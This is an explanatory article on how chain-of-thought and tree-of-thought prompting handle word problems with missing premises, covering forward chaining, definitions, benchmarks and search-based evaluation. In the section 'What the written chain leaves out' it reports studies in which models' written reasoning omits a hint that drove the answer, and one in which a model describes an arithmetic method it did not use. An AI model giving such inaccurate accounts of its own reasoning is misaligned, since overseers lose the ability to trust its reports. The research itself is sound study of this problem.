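# Chain-of-thought and tree-of-thought prompting on problems with missing premises

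## What is forward chaining, and when are premises incomplete?

Chain-of-thought (CoT) and tree-of-thought (ToT) prompting get a language model to work through a problem in steps. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, and the text a user supplies is called the prompt. In CoT, the prompt leads the model to write intermediate steps before its answer. In ToT, the model proposes several next steps, scores the partial solutions and searches among them. Both methods became popular because they help with multi-step arithmetic, logic and planning problems. These problems nearly always include all the information needed to solve them. When information is missing, models often make up a fact, reason on and on, or give a definite answer that nothing supports.

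In *Reverse Thinking Enhances Missing Information Detection in Large Language Models*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025) argue that CoT and ToT have trouble with missing information because they reason forward from the given information towards a solution, which assumes that the information is complete. They call this weakness "inherent to the forward reasoning approach itself". A rival explanation is that the fault lies in how developers train models and how people question them. It helps to look first at forward reasoning in its pure form, in a program that has had no training.

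### Working forward

A premise is a fact or rule stated in the problem, from which one may draw conclusions. A rule has conditions and a conclusion: if all the conditions hold, so does the conclusion. A derivation is a series of steps in which each step is either a premise or follows by a rule from earlier steps. Forward chaining builds derivations from the facts upwards. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *5.3 Propositional Definite Clauses*, a section of their artificial intelligence textbook, give a procedure that comes to this:

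1. Put the given facts on a list.
2. Look for a rule whose conditions are all on the list and whose conclusion is not.
3. If there is such a rule, add its conclusion to the list and go back to step 2.
4. If there is none, stop.

A program that wants only one answer can also stop as soon as that answer appears on the list.

In a small word problem, Trent is 5 years older than Jane, Jane is 3 years younger than Quinn, and Quinn is 30. The goal is to find Trent's age. The problem contains one fact, Quinn's age, and two rules: add 5 to Jane's age to get Trent's, and subtract 3 from Quinn's age to get Jane's. The program's list of known facts starts with "Quinn is 30". The rule for Trent does not apply yet, because Jane's age is not on the list. The rule for Jane does apply, and adds "Jane is 27". The rule for Trent then applies and adds "Trent is 32". No rule can add another fact, so the program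 stops.

Poole and Mackworth prove that the procedure never adds anything that does not follow from the premises. If it did, there would be a first such item on the list. The conditions of the rule that added it were already on the list, so they follow from the premises. But then the item follows from them too, which is a contradiction. The procedure also always halts, since it uses each rule at most once.

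If we delete "Quinn is 30" and run the program again, the list starts empty. Both rules need an age, so neither applies and the program stops without an answer. By the proof above, it cannot add a fact that doesn't follow from the premises. But the empty list doesn't show that Quinn's age would have been enough to answer the question. We could check what each unused rule was missing, but even here that turns up two candidates, Jane's age and Quinn's. In a system with hundreds of rules, most of the unused ones would be irrelevant to the question.

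So Liu and colleagues' claim is only partly true of the textbook program. Forward chaining has no step that checks whether the premises are sufficient to answer the question, but this does not mean that it produces false answers when they aren't.

### Working backward

Backward chaining starts from the goal and lists what one would have to know to reach it. Finding Trent's age requires Jane's, which requires Quinn's. No fact or rule gives Quinn's age, so the attempt fails at that missing premise.

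By itself, the procedure reports only that it failed, but a small change lets it ask a question at the point of failure. In *5.4 Querying the User*, Poole and Mackworth mark certain facts as ones the user may know and let the program ask about such a fact when it needs it. In their example of house wiring, the user asks whether a certain light is on. The program then asks for the positions of the two switches on that light's circuit, but does not ask about a third switch that serves another light. On the Trent problem, the same program would ask how old Quinn is. They add that a forward-chaining program can also be made to ask questions, provided something stops it from asking about every fact the user might know.

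In backward chaining, a dead end doesn't necessarily mean that a premise is missing, because there may be another way to reach the goal. In one of Poole and Mackworth's examples, the goal *a* requires *b* and *c*, and *b* follows either from *d* and *e* or from *g* and *e*. Nothing supplies *g*, but *a* can still be proved because *b* follows from *d* and *e*. A premise is missing only if every route fails. Backward chaining can also run forever on rules where forward chaining halts. For example, "Trent is 5 years older than Jane" lets a program work out either age from the other. A program that looks for Trent's age through Jane's, and Jane's through Trent's, will loop unless it keeps track of the goals it has already tried.

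Builders of practical rule-based programs had to deal with missing information from early on. In *Knowledge Technologies*, Milton (2008) describes MYCIN, a 1970s program that diagnosed blood infections using rules taken from expert physicians. He writes that such systems handle incomplete information by requesting more or making intelligent guesses. The MYCIN rule he prints marks its conclusion as a guess by giving a weight of 0.7 to the claim that an organism is staphylococcus.

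Another response is to work forward and give a conditional answer, which is a formula in the unknown quantity. If *q* is Quinn's unknown age, then Jane is *q* − 3 and Trent is *q* + 2. *From Good to Great* (2024), a paper about giving models tools such as a calculator, uses the same puzzle with Quinn aged 2,538,570, and the formula gives the right answer there too, 2,538,572. A conditional answer uses every premise in the problem, adds none, and shows readers which number is missing.

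### What follows from silence

If a program fails to derive a statement, the statement is unknown under the open-world assumption and false under the closed-world assumption. The plain rule systems above use the open-world assumption. As Poole and Mackworth explain, a "no" to a query means that the knowledge provided does not determine whether the statement is true, not that the statement is false.

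The closed-world assumption suits cases in which leaving a fact out implies that it is false. In Poole and Mackworth's *5.7 Complete Knowledge Assumption*, a user lists only the switches that are up, and the program concludes that every other switch is down. The assumption turns "if" into "if and only if". If the rules for a statement *a* have the conditions *b*₁ to *b*ₙ, then *a* is true exactly when at least one of those conditions is true. A statement with no rules or facts behind it is false. New information can therefore overturn old conclusions, whereas in the open system adding a premise never removes a conclusion. For example, if nobody mentions that a resort is on a beach, the program infers that it is not, and has to withdraw that inference when somebody does mention it.

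"Treating the premises as complete" can mean making the closed-world assumption or assuming that the problem is solvable. Only the second assumption leads a model to invent Quinn's age. Under the closed-world assumption, the Trent problem without its third premise makes "Quinn is 30" false, along with every other statement that gives Quinn a specific age. That result is absurd, since Quinn must have some age, but it doesn't produce a number. To get a number, the model must assume that the problem is solvable, and therefore that the missing value can be found in a convention, a typical case, or what the author probably meant.

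A solver also couldn't treat everything a problem leaves unstated as unknown. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025), a set of test problems in which a model must pick the right question to ask, includes this example: Janet had some eggs and ate one; how many does she have now? The paper translates this into the equation *y* = *x*₀ − *x*₁, with *x*₁ = 1. The equation is correct only if Janet did not also drop an egg or buy a dozen. Any sensible reader assumes that she didn't, though the problem doesn't mention it, but should not assume a value for *x*₀, which is also missing. Word problems therefore require a solver to assume that no unstated events happened (a closed world) while treating unstated quantities as unknown (an open world), and the problems don't include this rule.

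### Definitions

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, a study of how models respond to such gaps, give the definition that fits the Trent example most directly. Let *P* be a set of premises and *Q* a question, and let *F*(*P*, *Q*) be the set of answers that resolve *Q* and follow logically from *P*. Remove one premise from *P* to get *P*′. The pair (*P*′, *Q*) is a missing-premise problem if and only if

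|*F*(*P*, *Q*)| = 1 and |*F*(*P*′, *Q*)| ≠ 1.

A problem's premises are incomplete if it had exactly one valid answer before a premise was removed and no longer does. A problem whose premises determine exactly one answer is well-defined. With all three premises, the Trent problem has one valid answer, 32. Without Quinn's age, it has none, because Trent could be 12 or 70, and both are consistent with the remaining premises but neither follows from them. In ordinary deduction, whatever follows from fewer premises also follows from more, so removing a premise can eliminate the only valid answer but cannot create another.

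The definition works only if a formula does not count as resolving the question. "Trent is 2 years older than Quinn" follows from the premises whether or not they include Quinn's age. If it counted as an answer alongside 32, the complete problem would have two answers and would not qualify. This affects how researchers score models. On two of their four problem sets, Fan and colleagues told the grading model to count a formula with variables as an answer, not as abstention (declining to give a definite answer). *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ranks a conditional answer above a plain refusal. A model that replies "Quinn's age plus 2" would fail by the first standard and do well by the second.

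Those four sets also differ in how closely they match the definition. Fan and colleagues removed one necessary condition from each of 582 solvable problems in GSM8K, a standard collection of grade-school word problems, and 58 in MATH, a competition-level collection. These are missing-premise problems in the strict sense. Another 300 pair the text of one problem with the question from another. One, for example, tells a story about Paco's cookies and then asks how many pencils "she" has. The remaining 50 are formulas such as ln(*a* + *b*) with no values for the letters. The mismatched stories and bare formulas never had a unique answer, and Fan and colleagues rate both as easier to spot than a deleted number.

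Li and colleagues describe a problem by its variables, the values each variable may take, the constraints that link them, the values already assigned, and a target variable *y*. They call the problem "underspecified" (Fan and colleagues say "ill-posed") if the constraints and assignments together leave *y* unknown. This definition doesn't refer to an earlier, complete version of the problem. A sufficient set is a set of variables whose values, once known, would make *y* known too. For Janet's eggs, the smallest sufficient set is {*x*₀}, the number she started with. When the smallest sufficient set has one member, one question is enough, and a problem that needs *k* answers becomes a one-question problem after *k* − 1 questions.

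This shows that different premises can complete the same problem, which the definition by removal hides. In the Trent problem, Quinn's age was deleted, but Jane's age would work just as well, so there are two smallest sufficient sets. A model that asks how old Jane is has not misunderstood the problem. What is missing depends on the question and the remaining premises, and need not be the sentence the experimenter cut.

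Deciding whether a premise is missing can be harder than either definition suggests, because problems rely on common knowledge. A question about weekly earnings seldom mentions that a week has seven days. Liu and colleagues sort the conditions for an answer into those the problem states, those a reader can infer, and those that are absent. Researchers who delete premises have to check that the problem is no longer solvable. Fan and colleagues checked by hand. Tong and colleagues generated 120,000 problems for training and used a model to filter them. When human experts labelled 556 comparable problems, the filter agreed with them 93 percent of the time. That is good enough for training, but the training set could still contain a fair number of solvable problems.

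### What a missing premise is not

Missing premises are only one of many reasons why a question may deserve no definite answer. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) gathered 20 datasets of such questions and sorted them into six groups, which they say overlap. The relevant group consists of questions that would become answerable if someone supplied a key detail missing from their context. In their example, a dog owner with a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram asks how much to give, without mentioning the dog's weight.

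Li and colleagues distinguish ambiguous wording from missing premises by the stage at which the problem arises. A solver first translates the words into variables and constraints, then solves for the target. Wording is ambiguous when it allows several translations, each of which may be solvable. If the Trent problem included two people called Jane, for example, the solver would have to ask which one was meant, even if every age were given. A premise is missing when the translation is clear but the solver cannot then solve for the target.

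A false premise is harder to catch than a missing one because the solving does not fail. If the problem gives Quinn's age as 30 when Quinn is 40, forward chaining runs to the end, every step is correct, and nothing in the derivation shows that the answer is wrong. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) describes the corresponding errors in models, which may hallucinate a detail when context is missing or accept a false premise as true.

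In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) tested whether models object less when an unsupported premise supplies information missing from a problem. He took word problems from GSM8K and added to each question a premise that the problem did not support. Some premises were useless for the calculation ("Given that Jones was born in Ohio, what is the total in dollars?"), while others supplied a number ("Given that Jones sells each of them for $3"). When given the birthplace, a model replied that the problem contained no financial information, but when given the price, it multiplied 14 by $3 and answered 42. Across four fairly small models, the share of responses that flagged the question as unanswerable was 8 to 30 percentage points lower when the added premise was usable. Madiraju grants that accepting a price from the person who asks can be reasonable, since it amounts to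 answering "if the price is $3", so the result does not show that the models were careless. It does suggest that models object more reliably when a number is missing than when a doubtful one is supplied.

Finally, a model may lack a fact that is available elsewhere. Someone who asks who won yesterday's election has left nothing out, and a model trained last year can look up the answer. Other questions have no agreed answer, and Kirichenko and colleagues classify these separately because further detail from the user would not help. Quinn's age fits neither case. Quinn exists only in the problem, so the model cannot look up the age and can find it only by asking.

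## How does chain-of-thought prompting reach an answer, and how far is it forward chaining?

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced CoT prompting in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Researchers already knew that a model often does better if the prompt starts with a few similar questions and their answers. Wei and colleagues added the working between each question and its answer. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The ordinary prompt gives only the answer, 11, while the CoT prompt first explains that 2 cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. Both prompts end with a question about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 after the ordinary prompt, but after the CoT prompt it subtracted 20, added 6 and answered 9.

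Wei and colleagues wrote eight such examples by hand and used them for most of their arithmetic tests. Accuracy on GSM8K more than doubled for the largest models, but models well below 100 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) gained nothing and wrote fluent but illogical chains. To find out why the method worked, they also had the model write a row of dots instead of the steps and, in a separate test, write the steps after the answer. Neither variant did better than the ordinary prompt. So the steps have to come before the answer to help, and the gain does not come from extra text alone or from calling up relevant knowledge.

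In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) dropped the worked examples and added "Let's think step by step" after the question. With one OpenAI model, accuracy rose from 17.7 to 78.7 percent on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4 to 40.7 percent on GSM8K. Prompts with eight worked examples scored higher, at 93.0 and 48.7 percent.

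The researchers prompt the model twice. The first time, it writes its reasoning. They then give it the question and that reasoning, followed by "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and keep the first number it writes, so "probably 375 and 376" counts as 375. A model that had just noted that Quinn's age was missing would still have to complete a sentence that calls for a number. The tennis-ball example also ends in a definite answer. Neither form of the prompt shows the model what to do with a problem it cannot solve.

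### How one step leads to the next

A language model writes a small piece of text at a time, and each piece depends on everything before it. If *x* is the problem, *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the steps and *a* is the answer, the probability of the whole response is

*p*(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ, *a* | *x*) = *p*(*s*₁ | *x*) × *p*(*s*₂ | *x*, *s*₁) × … × *p*(*a* | *x*, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ).

This formula doesn't separate the premises from what the model has added. Suppose the Trent problem omits Quinn's age and the model's first step is "Quinn is 20". That is a fabricated premise, a claim that the problem neither states nor implies. The model can then correctly work out that Jane is 17 and Trent is 22, but every step after the first depends on the fabricated premise.

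Experiments confirm that earlier steps influence later ones. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted text into a model's reasoning, such as a worry about how pseudoscientists use Einstein's name, and the model then left Einstein out of answers that would normally include him. Errors can spread the same way. In an example from *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026), a small model misstated a sentence early in its chain, built its later attempts on the misstatement, and failed.

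But an early error does not always affect the final answer. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mapped 1,260 chains from five models, marking which earlier steps each step drew on. In the reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains before answering, most of the wrong steps did not feed into the final answer. These models checked a recent step about 19 times per chain, and the corrections that followed were usually improvements. I expect this checking to help less with a fabricated premise than with an arithmetic error, because nothing in the problem contradicts the premise. If the fabricated premise is that Quinn is 20, then Trent's age correctly comes out as 22, and redoing the arithmetic gives the same result.

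### From prompt to habit

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025) note in *To CoT or Not to CoT?* that systems such as ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 now write chains of thought on reasoning problems by default, without a special prompt. Developers go further with reasoning models, training them by reinforcement learning. Typically, the model attempts many problems and is rewarded for final answers that pass an automatic check.

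As a result, the wording of the prompt matters less than it did in 2022. In *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models*, Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026) gave four leading models of 2025 either worked examples or a plain instruction to reason step by step. On each of three sets of logic problems, the two prompts gave accuracies within one percentage point of each other. The training also makes models reason more alike. Lee and colleagues compared the structure of chains on a scale where 0 means identical. The chains of two ordinary models, Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3, differed by 0.083, but those of the corresponding reasoning models differed by only 0.010. Reasoning models still reason without the CoT prompt, so comparing their results with and without it can't isolate the effect of working in steps.

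CoT helps most on symbolic, mathematical and logical tasks. Sprague and colleagues collected 1,218 comparisons between CoT and direct answers from 110 papers. CoT raised average scores by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks the average barely changed, from 56.1 to 56.8. Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, as much as 95 percent of the gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the response.

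They also split the work into planning, such as turning a word problem into equations, and execution, or carrying out the calculation. CoT helped mainly with execution, and models did better still when they wrote the equations and left the calculation to a separate program. CoT is therefore most useful for work like that of a forward-chaining program, which repeatedly applies definite rules to definite facts.

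### Checking the steps one at a time

A correct answer does not prove that the steps before it were correct. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains that had led one model to right answers and found that all but two were sound. In *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, Saparov and He (2022) automated such checks with PrOntoQA, a set of artificial logic questions written in sentences so simple that software can translate each one back into formal logic.

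Saparov and He ran 48 experiments of 400 questions each on GPT-3 and InstructGPT, two families of OpenAI models, with eight worked examples in each prompt. Each question lists rules such as "Every carnivore is a mammal", introduces an individual, and asks whether a statement about it is true or false. The proof takes one, three or five steps, each applying a rule. Most versions of the questions use invented words such as "wumpus", so that a model cannot answer from general knowledge. Every question also includes a distracting sentence to prevent the model from answering by spotting a familiar word.

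The software then classified every step in the model's chain. Suppose all cats are carnivores, all carnivores are mammals, no carnivore is herbivorous, and Fae is a cat. The task is to show that Fae is not herbivorous.

| Kind of step | Example | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "Fae is a carnivore", so "Fae is not herbivorous" | Yes, by one rule |
| Skipping | "Fae is a cat", so "Fae is not herbivorous" | Yes, by two rules at once |
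| Misleading | "Fae is a carnivore", so "Fae is a mammal" | Yes, but it does not lead to the goal |
| Invalid | "Every carnivore is a cat" | No |

Most steps were valid, even in chains that ended in a wrong answer. When the largest model went wrong, its first departure from the proof was usually a misleading step, and far less often an invalid one. It would reach a point where several rules applied, pick one that led away from the goal, and often fail to return to the proof. The longer it went without returning, the less likely it was to do so. On the hardest questions, which took five steps and listed the rules in the reverse of the order the proof needed, it did no better than guessing.

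A forward-chaining program does not have this weakness. It also derives that Fae is a mammal, which is true but useless, but it goes on to apply every other rule, so the order affects only how long it takes. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) describes the drawback of forward chaining as producing only true statements, most of which do not help, with no easy way to know in advance which will. A single chain of thought follows one path, so its success depends on guessing which steps will help.

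A fabricated premise would count as an invalid step in this scheme, and the largest model's first error was seldom an invalid step. This shows that a model can stay within the premises when they are sufficient. PrOntoQA always supplies every premise the proof needs, so the result does not show what a model does when some are missing.

In 2023, *Testing the General Deductive Reasoning Capacity of Large Language Models*, by Saparov, Pang and colleagues, extended the questions to harder proofs using six rules of deduction and tested four models. The models could combine different rules in one proof but had trouble with proofs longer than those in the examples. Without a demonstration, none managed proof by cases, and only GPT-3.5 coped with proof by contradiction, which it did by using a different rule. Both forms of proof require a model to assume something, work out what follows, and keep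 treating it as an assumption. A conditional answer to a missing-premise problem requires a similar skill.

The original questions are now easy. Wang and colleagues report that all four of their leading models scored 100 percent on the five-step version. On new problems the researchers created, accuracy with CoT fell from 95.3 percent for proofs of one or two steps to 59.3 percent for proofs of 14 to 17. When the models translated the problem into logic and a separate program did the deduction, accuracy on the longest proofs was 73.7 percent.

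Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, found a similar decline when they made the right next step harder to identify. They asked models to find a path through a network, which is equivalent to chaining rules of the form "if A then B". On an older test, the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored 99 and 96 percent, but choosing the right direction rarely required looking more than two steps ahead. When the researchers increased the number of steps, up to 800, accuracy fell abruptly. A simple search program solves the same problems in time proportional to their size. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may stay accurate when they have to look further ahead.

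### Where CoT departs from the algorithm

CoT and forward chaining both start from the premises and add statements until the answer appears, but they have little else in common. Researchers who sort the steps in a chain by type treat this direction as normal. The labelling instructions in *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), for example, describe applying a rule, computing a value or drawing an inference as "the standard linear chain-of-thought mode".

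Unlike a forward-chaining program, which can use only the rules it has, a model can use anything it learned in training, including the common knowledge that word problems depend on. Lee and colleagues have two labels that a forward-chaining program doesn't need, one for facts that a model brings from outside the problem and another for assumptions that it marks as possibly untrue.

The same freedom allows the model to use false rules. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a set of facts and rules implies that Bob is green, furry, big and cold, and the question is whether he is white. A forward-chaining program would derive these facts, find that no further rule applies, and stop with the question open. The prompt told the model to use only explicit premises and offered "unknown" as an option, which was the right answer. Claude Sonnet 4 also derived that Bob is green, but then reasoned that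 a person in a logic problem typically has one main colour and concluded that Bob is not white.

A model also doesn't have to check that the inputs to a step are available, whereas the program applies a rule only when all its conditions are on the list. *LogicGraph* (2026) shows a chain in which the model QwQ-32B concluded that something was "controlled" from two facts, without citing the rule that connects them. People also leave out premises. In *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026), 230 steps in human-written proofs did not follow from the premises cited for them, but 191 of those steps did follow from the full set of premises in the problem. An uncited premise is often just careless writing, but it is a serious fault when the problem doesn't contain that premise.

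The program also stops when no rule applies, even if it hasn't reached the goal. CoT lacks this stopping condition, since a model can always write another sentence and stops when it produces a marker that ends the text, usually after an answer. A prompt can state the condition in words. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) includes a prompt that tells the model to apply a rule only if all its premises are among the known facts, and to continue until it reaches the goal or no new rule applies. But the model may not follow this instruction, as the example of Bob shows.

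Still, models can recognise that they have run out of premises when the task calls for it. *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs* (2026) tested this with sets of medical definitions, some of which lacked one to four of the statements needed to prove a conclusion. OpenAI's o4-mini detected the gaps with an F1 score of about 0.93, where 1 would mean no missed gaps and no false alarms. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, accuracy on questions whose correct answer was "uncertain" stayed above 94 percent even at the greatest length. That may not reflect an ability to recognise missing premises, because accuracy at the same length was 43 percent where the right answer was "true" and 29 percent where it was "false". A model that chose "uncertain" whenever it lost track of the reasoning would produce much the same pattern.

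A chain does not have to run forward. The labelling instructions in *Apriel-Reasoner* include a separate category for backward chaining, typically marked by phrases like "to reach X, we need...". *Prior Prompt Engineering for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives the example of a model that must make 24 from 12 and 2 and starts by dividing 24 by 2. In the Trent problem, a model could similarly work back from Trent's age until it reached the missing age, and that would still be CoT.

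This weakens the argument that CoT fails on missing premises because it reasons forward. A program that strictly reasons forward cannot reach "Trent is 22", because it cannot add Quinn's age. The model reaches it by taking a step that isn't allowed in forward chaining. Working forward may make a gap harder to notice, but something else must make the model fill it.

### What the written chain leaves out

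The written chain, which I have so far treated as a record of how the model reached its answer, can be incomplete. Richards, Sanz-Cruzado Puig and Mccreadie, in *Correct but Incomplete*, tested this with six small open models and 450 questions on arithmetic, science and general facts. They asked each question twice, the second time adding the correct answer presented as the user's guess. They then read the chains from 30 cases per model in which a wrong answer had become right.

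In 90 to 100 percent of these cases, depending on the model, the chain did not acknowledge the guess. Between 36 and 59 percent of those chains still gave a logically valid argument for the answer, so a reader would have no reason to suspect that a hint had played any part. One person labelled all 180 chains, and the researchers selected cases in which the hint had changed the outcome. They present the result as proof that such chains exist and do not estimate how common they are in ordinary use.

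*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes work by Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku internally adds 36 and 59. The model partly relied on something like a memorised table of approximate sums, but when they asked how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) interprets such omissions more mildly. It argues that an explanation in words compresses the process behind it and so shouldn't be expected to list every influence. A chain that omits a hint may therefore be incomplete without being false. This seems fair as a defence of chains in general, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know whether an answer rests on something outside the problem, because an incomplete chain hides that just as effectively as a false one.

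Missing-premise problems are easier to check in one respect than the cases that Richards and colleagues collected. In those cases, the problem supported the answer, so a model could write down a valid argument for it. If Quinn's age is missing, no valid argument leads from the premises to "Trent is 22". A model can leave "Quinn is 20" out of its chain and begin with "Jane is 17", but that step then has no support, and a careful reader can find the gap. An automatic grader may miss it. In the *LogicGraph* example, other language models acting as judges accepted the step despite its missing rule, apparently because they filled in the rule themselves, and only a formal checking program rejected it.

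## What does tree-of-thought prompting add, and does branching help when information is missing?

ToT lets a model try several reasoning paths, rather than the single path of a chain of thought, and drop those that look unpromising. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) based the method on research from the 1950s onwards by Newell, Shaw and Simon, who described problem solving as a search through a tree of partial solutions. On a problem with a missing premise, the model might notice the gap in one branch even if it misses it in the others. Or every branch might fail, which might reveal the gap.

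### How the search works

ToT divides the work between a language model and an ordinary program. The program stores the tree and selects which part to extend next. The model acts as the generator, proposing next steps, which Yao and colleagues call thoughts, and as the evaluator, judging how promising each partial solution is. A thought may be a few words, an equation or a paragraph. It should be short enough for the model to produce varied candidates, but long enough to judge.

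A state is the problem plus the thoughts so far. If *x* is the problem and *z*₁ to *z*ᵢ are the thoughts, the state is *s* = [*x*, *z*₁, …, *z*ᵢ]. Breadth-first search moves all the surviving states forward one step at a time:

1. Start with a set that contains only the problem *x*.
2. Have the generator propose *k* next thoughts for each state in the set.
3. Have the evaluator score every new state.
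4. Keep the *b* states with the highest scores and discard the rest, which is called pruning.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then write an answer from the best remaining state.

Depth-first search instead follows the most promising state as far as it leads. If the evaluator gives a state too low a score, the program prunes it, backtracks to the previous state and tries the next candidate. CoT is a tree with a single branch.

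### The Game of 24

In the Game of 24, a player has to make 24 from four numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, using each number exactly once. Yao and colleagues give the example 4, 9, 10 and 13. Each thought is one calculation, which replaces two numbers with their result, so three thoughts finish the game. The evaluator labels each state "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", according to whether the remaining numbers can make 24. Here are three possible first steps, with labels that a sensible evaluator might give:

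| First step | Numbers left | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | Sure | (10 − 4) × 4 = 24 |
| 10 × 13 = 130 | 4, 9, 130 | Impossible | 130 is too large |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | Maybe | No quick route to 24, but nothing obvious rules it out |

If the program keeps two states, it drops the second row and extends the other two. In the first row, 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6, and 4 × 6 = 24. No combination of 10, 13 and 13 makes 24, so keeping the third row only adds some work.

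Yao and colleagues ran their experiments with GPT-4 in May 2023, so the scores are dated. On 100 fairly hard games, GPT-4 succeeded 7.3 percent of the time when it answered directly and 4.0 percent with CoT. About 60 percent of the CoT chains had failed after the first calculation. ToT solved 45 percent of the games when it kept one state per step and 74 percent when it kept five. Keeping five states took nearly as much generated text as 100 separate CoT chains, but those 100 chains included a correct answer in only 49 percent of games. The gain was much smaller on 100 GSM8K problems, where CoT scored 86 percent and ToT 90.

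All these games had solutions. The evaluator judges whether the available material can reach the goal, which is close to what a missing-premise problem requires. But the algorithm applies that judgement only to the states the generator produces, never to the original problem. If four numbers could not make 24, the program would still keep the highest-scoring states, however low their scores, and write an answer from one of them. In Yao and colleagues' crossword experiments with depth-first search, the program output the deepest state it had explored, whether or not it was a solution.

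*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, a survey by Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), lists the choices open to a system that controls its own reasoning: commit to an answer, verify, branch, roll back or abstain. The published tree-of-thought algorithm has some version of each except abstaining.

### Generator against evaluator

In *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) assigned the model's two roles to open models of different sizes to find out which role matters more. They used the Game of 24 and a logic puzzle in which each of three characters either always lies or always tells the truth.

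| Task | Generator | Evaluator | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 8 billion parameters | 8 billion | 1.29% |
| Game of 24 | 8 billion | 70 billion | 1.85% |
| Game of 24 | 70 billion | 2 billion | 10.76% |
| Game of 24 | 70 billion | 8 billion | 33.38% |
| Game of 24 | 70 billion | 70 billion | 33.76% |
| Liars and truth-tellers | 8 billion | 70 billion | 21.33% |
| Liars and truth-tellers | 70 billion | 8 billion | 52.00% |

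A larger generator helped far more than a larger evaluator. With the small generator, ToT did worse on the Game of 24 than asking directly for the answer, which succeeded 2.28 percent of the time. Yao and colleagues had seen the same pattern with GPT-4 and the weaker GPT-3.5. ToT solved 64 percent of games when GPT-4 generated and GPT-3.5 evaluated, but 31 percent when they swapped roles.

The evaluator still has to be good enough for tree-of-thought to help. With the 2-billion-parameter evaluator, the large generator barely beat its CoT score of 10.44 percent. Chen and colleagues also cite earlier work by Ziru Chen and others, who concluded that tree search is worthwhile only if the evaluator is at least 90 percent accurate. That work tested a single generator, so it could not compare the roles of the generator and the evaluator.

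An evaluator can choose only among the thoughts it receives, so if no branch mentions that Quinn's age is missing, even a perfect evaluator cannot select one that does. The generator therefore matters for missing premises too, but the rest of the finding may not carry over. In the Game of 24, the evaluator judges whether the numbers can make 24, a clear standard that a fairly small model can apply. In a missing-premise problem, the standard itself may be wrong. An evaluator that looks for progress towards a number could apply that standard correctly and still choose a fabricated answer.

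### The age problem as a tree

Suppose a model uses ToT on the Trent problem without Quinn's age. What follows is an illustration, not an experiment. In the version that Yao and colleagues used for GSM8K, the model writes five strategies and votes for the best, then writes five solutions based on that strategy and votes again. The prompt requires each solution to end with "the answer is n", where n is a number. The solutions might include these:

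| Branch | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | Suppose Quinn is 20. Then Jane is 17. | Trent is 22 |
| B | Suppose Quinn is 30. Then Jane is 27. | Trent is 32 |
| C | Let Quinn's age be *q*. Then Jane is *q* − 3. | Trent is *q* + 2 |
| D | The problem does not give Quinn's age. | No number |

Branches A and B rely on fabricated premises, while C gives a conditional answer and D abstains. C and D are sound, but they break the required format because neither ends in a number. An evaluator that rewards progress towards a number may therefore vote them down and choose A or B.

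Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, restates ToT in the terms computer scientists use for search programs. The root of the tree is the prompt, which supplies the starting situation and the goal. Every branch starts from that prompt and varies only the steps that follow, so adding branches does not add a check on whether the prompt contains enough information.

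Sharon also separates the evaluator from the goal test, which decides whether a state is a finished solution. In the Game of 24, a program can run this test by calculating whether the expression equals 24. For most of the mathematical systems in Sharon's survey, researchers checked correctness by comparing the result with a reference answer, which the search could not use. On the Trent problem, a test that only checked for a number would accept either 22 or 32.

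When there is no formal test, pruning removes the lowest-ranked branches, which are not necessarily the invalid ones. Sharon makes this point about creative writing, but it also applies to a tree that discards "*q* + 2" in favour of 22.

All of this can be avoided. A thought can be any piece of text, including a backward step or a request for Quinn's age, and a capable evaluator may detect that nothing supports "Quinn is 20". The search can also include what Sharon calls a state validator, which rejects a step if its conditions do not hold. In Sharon's example, a plan moves block A while block B is on top of it, and the validator removes that plan from the tree. A validator that required a source for every number would also reject "Quinn is 20".

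All four branches in this illustration work forward, and two of them handle the gap correctly. The error here comes from the choice between branches, rather than from the forward direction that Liu and colleagues blame for ToT's weakness. That choice depends on the required format and the evaluator's standard. The generator may also never propose C or D.

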